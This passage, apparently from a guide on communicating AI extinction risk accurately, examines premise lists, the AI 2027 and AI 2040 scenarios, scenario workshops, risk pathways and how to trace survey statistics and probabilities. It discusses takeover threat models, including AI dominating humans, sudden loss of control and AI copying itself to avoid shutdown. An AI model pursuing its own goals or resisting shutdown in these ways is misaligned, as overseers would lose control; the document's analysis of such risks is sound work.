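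A year earlier, in spring 2022, the same organisation had offered $20,000 in prizes for arguments of a sentence or a paragraph on why AI safety matters, aimed at policymakers, technology executives and machine learning researchers. A critic on LessWrong, the online forum where the organisers announced the competition, objected that it rewarded arguments for being convincing, whether or not they were true, and paid for only one side of the case. Defenders answered that careful explanation had persuaded few people in power and that time might be short.

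The critic was right that when judges choose the most convincing of many entries, writers who exaggerate have an advantage, even if everyone enters in good faith. The organisers could have reduced that advantage by having specialists reject inaccurate entries before anyone scored the rest for persuasiveness. They could also have paid for the best short rebuttals, which would have shown them where each argument was weak.

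### A list of premises

A speaker who wants the listener to know the reasons can set them out as numbered steps. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* does this for ten lines of reasoning and gives counterarguments to each. Some of the arguments concern AI systems with bad goals. Others concern people who use AI to build new weapons, competition that pushes everyone into taking risks, or change that comes too fast for humans to steer. The "second species" argument is one of the easiest to remember:

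1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because they think and coordinate better.
2. If another "species" appears with better abilities than humans, it will come to dominate humans in the same way.
3. AI will in effect be such a species.
4. Therefore AI will dominate humans.

AI Impacts gives three replies. First, humans may owe their position more to culture, which lets them store and pass on information, than to individual intelligence. Second, intelligence does not seem to bring dominance among other animals, since elephants are much cleverer than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. Third, dominance need not end in extinction. Powerful countries have controlled weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonies eventually became independent.

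The first two replies dispute step 1, and the third accepts the conclusion but denies that it means extinction. The main advantage of a numbered list over the one-sentence statement is that an unconvinced listener can say which step she rejects, instead of only that she doesn't believe the claim. The speaker can then answer that objection without starting again.

Ten lists are harder to remember than one sentence, however. AI Impacts warns that the arguments often describe the same route to the same catastrophe in different terms, so someone who finds five of them plausible does not have five independent reasons to worry. The tenth argument is that the median expert or forecaster in several groups gives extinction or similar disempowerment a substantial chance, often between 0.4% and 5%. It includes no account of how AI would cause harm. The obvious reply is that none of these groups has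 shown any skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. Anyone who repeats the 2023 statement is relying on this tenth argument, knowingly or not. AI Impacts later surveyed people on how convincing they found the arguments.

### Compressing five premises into one sentence

We can see what compression removes by combining steps from three of the AI Impacts arguments:

1. Companies will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own.
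2. Developers do not understand the mechanisms inside these systems.
3. Developers will not find out in time how to give the systems goals that are compatible with human welfare.
4. The systems will become so capable that they gain the power to achieve their goals.
5. If humans lose control of the future, it will probably go very badly for them, and they may all die.

A campaigner might shorten this to "AI companies are building machines that will overpower us, they don't understand how these machines work or how to make them safe, and we could all die." This leaves out the first premise, that the machines pursue goals, although it sounds complete and includes the second through fifth premises in some form.

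The missing premise explains why a machine would overpower anyone. A chess program outplays every human, yet nobody worries that it will take over the world. Without the premise, a thoughtful listener will ask why AI should be any different, and someone who has heard only the sentence cannot tell her. She may then invent a reason. If she decides that the machines will malfunction, she will ask for better testing, and if she imagines that they will come to hate people, she will probably dismiss the idea as a film plot.

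The campaigner can do better in about the same number of words: "AI companies are building machines that will pursue goals of their own and overpower us, nobody knows how to make those goals safe for people, and we could all die." This version omits the second premise, which does less damage because that premise only supported the third. The listener has to take it on trust that nobody can make the goals safe, but she can still explain how the disaster would happen. A writer who has to cut a premise should cut one that supports another premise before one that connects two steps of the story.

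Both sentences also lose the speaker's uncertainty. Suppose she thinks each premise is 80% likely, given that the earlier ones are true. The probability that all five are true is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

A speaker may be fairly confident in each step of her argument but still think that at least one is probably wrong. The word "could" doesn't convey that probability, so she has to state the number if she wants people to repeat it.

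### Dated stories

On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear missiles strike Kansas City and people in the surrounding towns die of burns and radiation sickness. William Adams of George Washington University and his colleagues surveyed Americans by telephone just before and just after the broadcast and found very little change in opinions on arms policy. Other researchers found that the film affected how much viewers thought and worried about nuclear war more than what they wanted the government to do. President Ronald Reagan, who had seen it in advance, wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He signed an arms control treaty with the Soviet Union in 1987, but he had disliked nuclear weapons for years, so we don't know whether the film influenced that decision.

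Viewers in 1983 already knew that a nuclear war would be terrible. The film made that vivid but told them little that was new, and it left unclear which side had fired first. A story about AI has more to explain, because most readers have no idea how chatbots could lead to human extinction. The 1983 result may therefore underestimate how much people can learn from such a story, but it is a good reason to doubt that fear alone changes anyone's view of policy.

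*AI 2027* is an attempt at such a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, started from the month of publication and repeatedly wrote down what they thought was most likely to happen next. In their story, AI companies automate their own research in 2027, progress speeds up enormously, and the story ends in either extinction or a permanent concentration of power in very few hands. Kokotajlo told Clara Collier, in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), that the method involved making "a bunch of stuff up".

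The story reached far more people than a technical report would have. Almost a million visited the website in the first few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project's review of reactions to *AI 2027*, and team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. It also gave people a sequence of events to argue about. But readers tend to treat the dates as the main claim. The team moved its dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026, as the forecasting firm FutureSearch records, although the reasons why automated research might be dangerous had not changed. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Gary Marcus, who testified alongside Altman in 2023, called such stories "practically marketing materials" for AI companies, which can raise more money if investors believe that superhuman AI is close.

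Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, telling the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." In that interview he doubted whether the United States could pause if China did not, a rare indication of what a powerful reader took from a shareable model. The essay *se gyges response to ai 2027* argues that people generally read the story as a warning about competition with China, when its authors meant to warn about unsafe AI. Other readers thought this was too harsh, because Washington had for years treated every new technology as a contest with China, and Vance was at least willing to discuss a pause on the grounds that AI might escape human control. The best test would have been to ask him to retell the story in his own words, but nobody did. He certainly remembered the race, which was part of the plot, but writers of a long story cannot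 choose which part a reader will repeat.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second story, *AI 2040*, this time about what it thinks governments should do. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. They track nearly all the world's AI chips, open AI research to inspection and let companies in other countries catch up. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2040* calls this Plan A and compares it with four alternatives, which range from racing ahead to shutting everything down. The group does not expect governments to adopt the plan. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it is still good to recommend what would work, even to an audience that will probably ignore it.

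The authors use the term "scenario scrutiny" for writing out, year by year, how a policy would succeed. They think most AI policy proposals fail this test, and they found a weakness in their own. In a conversation with Lawfare in August 2026, Kokotajlo partly regretted that nothing important happens in the story until the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic rules would probably come first and make the deal easier to reach. Writing a one-sentence call for an international agreement would not have exposed this problem, because the authors would not have had to describe what happened in 2028.

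*AI 2040* is much harder to repeat than *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo said in the same conversation that Plan A was hard to sum up in a slogan, and suggested "verified slowdown". That phrase leaves out open research and spreading power to more countries, both of which *AI 2040* presents as essential.

Scott Alexander, who helped to write both stories, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team took the section on dividing up the galaxies out of the main text because they worried that Washington policymakers would "get weirded out". The story also calls universal basic income a "citizen's dividend", because someone warned him not to use the term "UBI". The galaxies remain in an epilogue and a supplement, so this is closer to selective emphasis than to concealment. A commenter in *ai 2040 plan a thread* still doubted that politicians were the right audience and suspected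 that much of the piece was too "out there" to persuade them.

In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, a five-minute talk to a Senate subcommittee, Kokotajlo (2026) named neither story. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to automate AI research and had about a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028. He then described a recent attack on the AI company Hugging Face by a "swarm" of about a thousand AI agents. If the big companies automate their research, he said, they will have swarms hundreds of times larger, and people who now manage AI employees will become more like a board of directors whose company consists entirely of AIs.

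A senator could easily repeat the comparison with the swarm. It scales up something that has already happened, so she doesn't have to remember a fictional plot. But in the talk, Kokotajlo called automated AI research "a recipe for disaster" and never mentioned extinction, although *AI 2040* says the current race "could easily get us all killed". The senator would know why Kokotajlo expects people to lose track of what AI is doing, but she would have to guess how bad he thinks the result might be.

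### Sets of alternative futures

A single story ties the speaker to one version of events. Scenario planners avoid this by describing several futures and asking which policies would help in each. Convergence Analysis, a research group on AI strategy, explains that planners usually pick a few uncertainties, give each one two or three possible values, and combine them. For example, three guesses about when human-level AI will arrive and three about how hard it will be to make safe give nine scenarios. The number quickly becomes unmanageable. One team listed 14 uncertainties with 47 values between them, which produced 15,116,544 combinations. The team used a computer and a survey of experts to reduce these to four.

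In spring 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop called AI Pathways to help US policymakers compare ways of reducing the risk from AI. About 20 forecasters and specialists worked with four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how quickly AI advanced and whether companies and countries cooperated or competed. The participants listed developments that could push the world towards each scenario, matched policies to them, and estimated probabilities. In one scenario, terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in several countries, the news coverage causes an outcry, and governments agree to a pause. The participants who wrote it evidently thought that a more immediate harm could lead governments to restrict the most powerful AI.

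The workshop gave numerical forecasts with its scenarios, which few other sets of scenarios do, but the forecasts are fragile because only five or six people, on average, answered each question. The median chance of more than ten developers at the forefront of AI in 2030 was 51% or 68%, depending on policy towards computer hardware, and one or two people changing their minds could remove most of that gap. Metaculus warned readers against treating the forecasts as fully authoritative.

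The Canadian government was more directly involved in a workshop in Ottawa in March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, ran it with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe the five futures for 2030 that they discussed:

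- AI stops improving.
- AI becomes advanced and mostly controllable, but society grows fragile as it comes to depend on it.
- Two or more rivals control superintelligent systems, and war becomes more likely.
- A single actor controls superintelligence and could impose a global tyranny.
- Nobody can control superintelligence, and it threatens humanity's existence.

This form suits officials because they need only ask of these futures, "What if they occurred?" An intelligence officer can spend an afternoon on the fifth future without telling her colleagues that she believes in it. The report that followed recommends that governments prevent anyone from building superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. That is a bold proposal from a meeting co-hosted by a government, though the authors say that participants and their employers do not necessarily agree with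 it.

The drawback is that a list makes its items look equally likely. The fifth future gets the same space as the first, and a busy reader may take the middle of the list as the sensible forecast. The authors say that a complete stall looks unlikely at current rates of progress, but they give no probabilities for the five futures. A speaker who thinks the fifth is by far the most likely would have to tell the room so to pass Soares's test of candour.

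### Step-by-step risk pathways

Engineers who study accidents often trace a path from a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, through an event to its consequences. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, does the same for six kinds of catastrophe, because he thinks most warnings about extinction are too vague about the steps in between. Two of his pathways concern loss of control:

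| | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A superintelligent AI | AI systems with general abilities |
| Event | The AI creates bioweapons and builds drones | AI displaces human workers |
| Consequence | Human extinction | Humans lose their autonomy |
| Where to act | Early, by halting development before AI becomes too capable | Late, by managing how AI enters society and meeting people's needs |

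The last row is the most useful to a policymaker. In the sudden case, people can do little once the system exists, so the only good time to act is before developers build it. In the gradual case, the hazard is also the product everyone wants, so it is hard to prevent and most of the work comes later. A listener who can repeat the pathway can also explain why a particular law might help.

Chin took the sudden pathway from a work of fiction and accepts that some people will find it unrealistic. The usual argument for a sudden takeover is that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals would find some way to win, and it does not depend on drones or any other particular method. Naming a method helps listeners picture the takeover, but they may then explain why drones would not work and believe they have answered the whole argument. If the speaker names no method, they may decide that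 she has nothing specific in mind. She can say that drones are one of many examples, but listeners are more likely to remember the drones than the caveat.

Detail also makes probability harder to judge. Each step added to a story makes the whole story less likely, since one more thing has to happen, but a detailed story often feels more believable than a vague one. To deal with this, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed accounts of AI catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. The writers could then be as vivid as they liked without having to vouch for how likely their accounts were.

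The US government already uses something close to the first half of this method for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses in a scenario where a car bomb explodes at 11:00 a.m. on a named street corner in Atlanta and scatters radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres downwind. Insurers can do this because they know which buildings they cover and how many people work in them. Underwriters pricing an AI takeover would have no such records, so their estimates would depend much more on whether they found the story convincing.

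## Checking a message for accuracy

Any warning will contain claims that a listener can look up, such as a percentage, a quotation or a date. A campaigner should check these before testing the message on an audience, because a false claim may well score higher than a true one. She needs to trace each claim to its source, decide whether to state a probability, take care with dates, and ask experts to look for mistakes.

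### Tracing claims to their sources

*Meeting Cheat Sheet* is a set of notes for citizens who meet legislators to talk about existential risk from AI. It gives some good advice, such as saying "I don't know" when that is true. It also lists statistics to mention, and versions of these appear in a lot of campaign material.

Campaigners often say that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. The sheet goes further, putting experts' estimates between 10% and 50% and adding, "Even the floor is 10%." The usual source for the first claim is an October 2023 survey, which contradicts the second. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report emailing everyone they could find who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a rate of 15%.

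Nearly all the respondents estimated how likely advanced AI was to have various long-run effects, from extremely good to extremely bad. Each also answered one of three more direct questions, assigned at random:

| Researchers estimated the chance that | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| advanced AI has extremely bad effects, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| advances in AI cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16% |
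| people's inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19% |
| advances in AI cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% |

Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave a chance of 10% or more. That share reached half only on the question about control. On the other three questions, at least half answered 5% or less, so 10% is not the lowest estimate they gave.

The people who were asked the control question also gave a median twice as high as the median for extinction from AI by any means. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways it could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them together. The same thing happened in the 2022 survey. Naming a mechanism probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

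None of the questions was about extinction alone. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary. Some respondents wrote in about other outcomes, and only a minority may have had literal extinction in mind.

Given the low response rate, worried researchers may have been more likely to take part. Grace answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. Researchers who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that the result was not caused by worried people being overrepresented. It does not address criticism of the questions themselves, such as that in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, and the odd result on control gives that criticism some support.

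*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey that instead used an open question to ask more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. It concludes from the answers that extinction is not their main worry. In the same survey, 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9% saw more risks, according to Tech Brew (2025). The response rate was only 4%, according to AI Impacts, but the results are compatible with those of the survey by Grace and colleagues. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance, expect AI to do more good than harm, and worry most about disinformation. In the Grace survey, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and almost half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

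Opinion may have moved since the 2023 survey, in which 35% of researchers said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future and 38% said faster progress would. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A campaigner would need to check that the two surveys put similar questions to similar people before saying that opinion has shifted.

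The sheet also attributes an estimate of a "10-25% chance of civilizational catastrophe" to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He gave that range in a 2023 interview on the podcast The Logan Bartlett Show. He gave the answer that Bensinger found so vague, a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", at a conference in Washington in September 2025. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), the interviewer had asked for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster. Amodei said he hated the term, and also gave a 75% chance that things go "really, really well".

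Reporters quoted him correctly but interpreted the 25% in their own ways. Axios defined p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity. Windows Central wrote of a 25% chance "of AI dooming us all". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took him to mean a mixture of existential risks, misuse and threats to "societal systems". A year later, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put his 25% next to Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% estimate for extinction.

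Amodei's two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mediocre future. Either he was speaking loosely or "really, really badly" covers much besides extinction. Shlegeris's guess that Amodei puts catastrophe from misaligned AI below 5% fits the second explanation. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, was more specific in September 2026, when he put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. A campaigner can repeat that estimate as it stands because he named the outcome and the period, though he was speaking for himself.

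The sheet's claim that 97% of Americans agree AI needs rules is true. Vigers and Lall describe the nationally representative Gallup poll behind it in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. But people disagreed about who should write the rules. They could evidently choose more than one answer, and 54% said the government, 53% said companies working together, and 16% said each company for itself. The 97% therefore includes people who would let a company write its own rules, and Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted.

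The sheet tells citizens to ask next for a ban on superintelligence, and a legislator who has just heard "97%" may think that almost everyone supports one. Giving that impression would be paltering, even though the number is correct. The sheet also gives a figure of 64% for the ban, which is the one to trace and use.

Asked to choose, 80% of respondents to the Gallup poll wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred speed. People may be more hesitant about a specific proposal after hearing the arguments against it. In the summer of 2025, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland asked 1,202 adults about a proposal for the government to test AI programs that make important decisions about people's lives, in areas such as hiring and healthcare. Majorities of 59% to 69% found the arguments against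 it convincing, although the public was still more wary of unconstrained AI than of regulation.

These are wordings that the sources support:

| Common version | Accurate version |
|---|---|
| Half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. | In a 2023 survey, 38% to 51% of AI researchers, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something about as bad. The median answer was 5% or 10%. |
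| The head of Anthropic says there is a 25% chance AI will kill us all. | The head of Anthropic says there is a 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly". |
| 97% of Americans want the government to regulate AI. | In a 2025 poll, 97% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety, and 54% wanted the government to write them. |

The first accurate version is too long for a speech. If its qualifications don't fit, it is better to drop the number too and say that many AI researchers think there is a real chance of a disaster as bad as extinction.

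Some claims have no source to trace. For example, the sheet says that AI's creators understand about 3% of it, but it's hard to see how anyone could measure that. A campaigner can instead say that developers cannot fully predict how a model will behave after training.

### Whether to state a probability

Even a correctly quoted probability can mislead if nobody has a good basis for it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no estimate of the probability of extinction from AI has a good basis. They say that a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that an expert's estimate of 10% doesn't provide one.

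They consider how a forecaster might justify a probability of extinction from AI. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. For asteroids, scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to work out how large an impact would ruin harvests worldwide, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which varies enormously. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters (people trained in forecasting, with methods that have worked well on geopolitical questions) spent months trying to persuade each other. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Among the AI experts, a quarter said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less.

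We would normally trust whichever forecaster has the better record. Narayanan and Kapoor show why this fails for rare disasters. Imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a second who also knows it but never goes below 1%. The second says 1% even when the truth is one in a million. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only about one forecast in a hundred. On those, a standard scoring rule, the logarithmic score, costs the second forecaster about a hundredth of a point. Her average loss per forecast is therefore roughly

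0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 points

Luck moves a single score by about 0.3 points. Averaging over *N* forecasts shrinks the effect of luck in proportion to 1/√*N*, so it takes on the order of 100 million forecasts to tell the two apart reliably. The Brier score, another common rule, requires about a trillion. A forecaster could exaggerate rare disasters ten-thousandfold throughout her career and nobody could tell from her scores.

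They also suspect that estimates of AI risk tend to be too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside possible reasons for underestimates because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions.

Narayanan and Kapoor assert that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. One of their readers asked whether uncertainty about the risk also weakens this claim. If nobody can estimate the risk, they cannot be confident that the claim is true. They recommend policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader wanted the same policies to do good if the risk is high.

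Grace replies more broadly in the AI Impacts FAQ that governments cannot avoid guessing. A government that lets companies carry on is betting that the risk is small, and it never has to defend that guess because it never states it. Researchers' estimates also refute the once common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. Grace agrees that the figures are rough, and would investigate urgently before acting on the exact numbers.

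One experiment gives some support to Grace's critics. Researchers showed college graduates the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for the chance of existential catastrophe in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of graduates who answered in the usual way. Grace doubts that AI researchers would do the same. Someone whose real guess was one in a million would probably type 0 or 1 in the percentage box, and seems unlikely to type 5. She may be right, and could test this by showing the lightning example to half the respondents in her next survey.

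A message's accuracy depends a lot on whether it presents a probability as a belief or a measurement. "I think there's a one-in-three chance" reports the speaker's belief, and a listener can ask for her reasons. "Experts calculate a 10% risk" describes a measurement that nobody has made. The sheet tells citizens to say that nobody would board an airplane with a 10% chance of crashing. This comparison invites listeners to mistake a belief for a measurement, because engineers can count plane crashes. Axios points out that inside an AI lab 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears something like a one-in-ten warning from Boeing's head of safety. It may be reasonable to be frightened by both, but only the Boeing warning would be based on records of past flights.

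Numbers can also fail to convey alarm. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using the term "techno-optimist". Speakers who give a number should also say whether they find it frightening.

She should also say what the number assumes. "A 10% chance of extinction from AI" might mean the chance if companies carry on as they are, or the chance after governments have done their best to prevent it. Another of their readers used asteroids to explain the difference. If we found a large one heading for Earth, we would try to deflect it, so the chance of extinction is lower when the estimate includes that effort. It would be absurd to conclude from the lower figure that the effort is unnecessary.

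A careful version would be "If companies carry on as they are, I think there's about a one-in-three chance that AI kills everyone by 2050. That's my own judgement, and some very good forecasters put it far below 1%." A speaker with no estimate of her own shouldn't use someone else's. She can give her reasons for worrying and leave out the number, as the Center for AI Safety did in its 2023 statement. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the statement's bluntness but reject what it says.

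### Dates

In 2023 some people who feared existential risk from AI worried that the warnings had succeeded too soon. If dangerous AI was more than ten years away, then by 2028 the public would have seen useful products and some of the nearer-term harms, but no catastrophe. The alarm of 2023 would look silly, and politicians who had staked their reputations on it would be embarrassed. Nobody would want to hear about the danger again, even though it might be about to become acute. These people advised campaigners to say openly that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, that it could well take more than a decade, and that the work has to start now anyway.

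Others replied that AI would be doing such impressive things by 2033 that few people would feel misled. Those who were worried answered that if people saw great benefits and no disaster, they would be even more likely to decide that the "doomers" had raised a false alarm.

So far, the people who were less worried about this have been closer to right about the speed of the technology. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had expected more progress than most people did, but he predicted that AI models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

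Forecasters have moved their dates accordingly. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published a *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in which all the authors expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. But in a debate Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation.

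The worry about credibility remains, because Todd scored forecasts of what AI can do and how much money it makes. Very capable AI could arrive early and cause no catastrophe for years, and the public will judge an extinction message by whether the catastrophe happens. Shorter forecasts also mean the public will judge the message sooner.

Shortening a forecast too much can make even a perfect forecaster look wrong. Kokotajlo gives even odds that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. If a message shortens this to "by 2028", it has a 50% chance of being wrong even if his estimate is exactly right. The writer can avoid this by giving two dates, for example even odds by the end of 2028 and a one-in-ten chance that it takes until the 2040s.

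Citing a survey of experts does not solve the problem, because experts' answers change from year to year and depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, 13 years earlier than the answer a year before. The date for machines doing every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, was 2116. Researchers who were asked for the year when the chance would reach 50% put machines doing every task 17 years away, while the probabilities that others gave for fixed years implied 34 years.

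A speaker can honestly protect her credibility by stating her conditions and separating the arrival of a capability from the harm it might do. If she says "AI will kill us by 2035" and governments act on the warning and everyone lives, her claim will seem false. She can avoid this by saying "If companies build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it, I expect it to kill us, and they may be able to build it within a few years." But a warning with enough conditions can never be proved wrong, so she should also say what would make her less worried, and by when.

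### Asking experts

Experts can catch mistakes that tracing misses, such as a wrong account of how developers train a model. They can also say whether they like a text, but that is separate from whether it is accurate.

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) reports a small pilot study in which 28 machine learning researchers, chosen at random from authors at leading conferences, rated eight introductions to AI safety. They scored each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. They preferred technical pieces by people in their own field, and rated a series of posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt highest. Joe Carlsmith's talk on AI systems that seek power came last, just below Ajeya Cotra's essay on why such systems could be hard to align, though both are popular among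 effective altruists. The researchers repeatedly asked for empirical evidence and the views of AI researchers, and complained about philosophy, speculation and too much emphasis on fear or existential risk.

The ranking at the top is uncertain. Steinhardt's posts averaged 5.7 for liking, and the runner-up, a talk by Gates, who was also running the study, averaged 5.4. One reader calculated that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 29% of the time. Everyone went through the material in the same order and knew who had written it, so tiredness and reputation may have affected the scores.

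Another reader noticed that the two least popular pieces were perhaps the most direct about existential risk. A campaigner who imitated the winners might end up with a text that researchers like because it makes weaker claims. A third reader objected that the study seemed to take the arguments for granted and look only for better ways to present them. A researcher who calls a text speculative may be expressing a taste or may have found a real gap in the argument, and a score of 3 out of 7 doesn't show which. High marks from experts are good evidence that a text won't embarrass its author in front of other experts, but weak evidence that it is true, because people tend to like what they already believe.

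Field (2025) surveyed experts' beliefs about AI risk in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 took part. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people could always switch off, and others saw it as an agent that might resist. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks.

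Each participant then read one of four passages, assigned at random. They included a warning from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a dramatic scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner and, for comparison, a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, and Field found no statistically significant effect. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the study could have missed a small or moderate effect.

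Field suggests that experts may be sceptical because they don't know the research. He writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. In his results, however, 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well, and at least 37% knew a little about it. Anyone who quotes the abstract will repeat the error, so it is worth checking a claim against the paper's results.

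The link between knowledge and worry is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so differences in knowledge account for about 5% of the variation in opinion (the square of the correlation). Some of that link may exist because worry leads to knowledge, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

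A more intensive project tested whether explanation would close the gap. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

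| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI more capable than humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics and the concerned group agreed that very capable AI was coming but disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Both groups also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even the answer to that question was expected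 to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

One commenter thought the result seriously weakened the concerned side's case, because an argument that fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records and little to lose by changing their minds probably isn't good enough. Another answered that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a longer argument than someone who expects more of the same. The institute had also chosen people because they disagreed strongly, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade. Todd later found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to trust them less about its speed but has little bearing on the main disagreement, which was over what very capable AI would do to people.

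The institute judged that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first point in the concerned group's account of its own position, which was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. If people can miss the main point after 80 hours, a campaigner should ask her reviewers to restate her message before they criticise it.

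The campaigner should choose reviewers from both camps and ask each which sentences are false and what they would write instead. Take the sentence "AI companies are building machines that will pursue goals of their own and overpower us." A machine learning engineer can confirm that companies are trying to build systems that pursue goals. A sceptic will object to "will", and in Field's survey 37% of experts agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. The campaigner can keep her prediction but should present it as one, so that the sceptic can't call the sentence false, though he will still dislike it: "AI companies are trying to build machines that pursue goals on their own, and I expect those machines to overpower us."

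## Designing a message test and reading its result

A campaigner may have several accurate ways to give the same warning, and an experienced colleague probably can't tell her which will work best. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study in which people from campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups tried to predict the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues. They did no better than members of the public.

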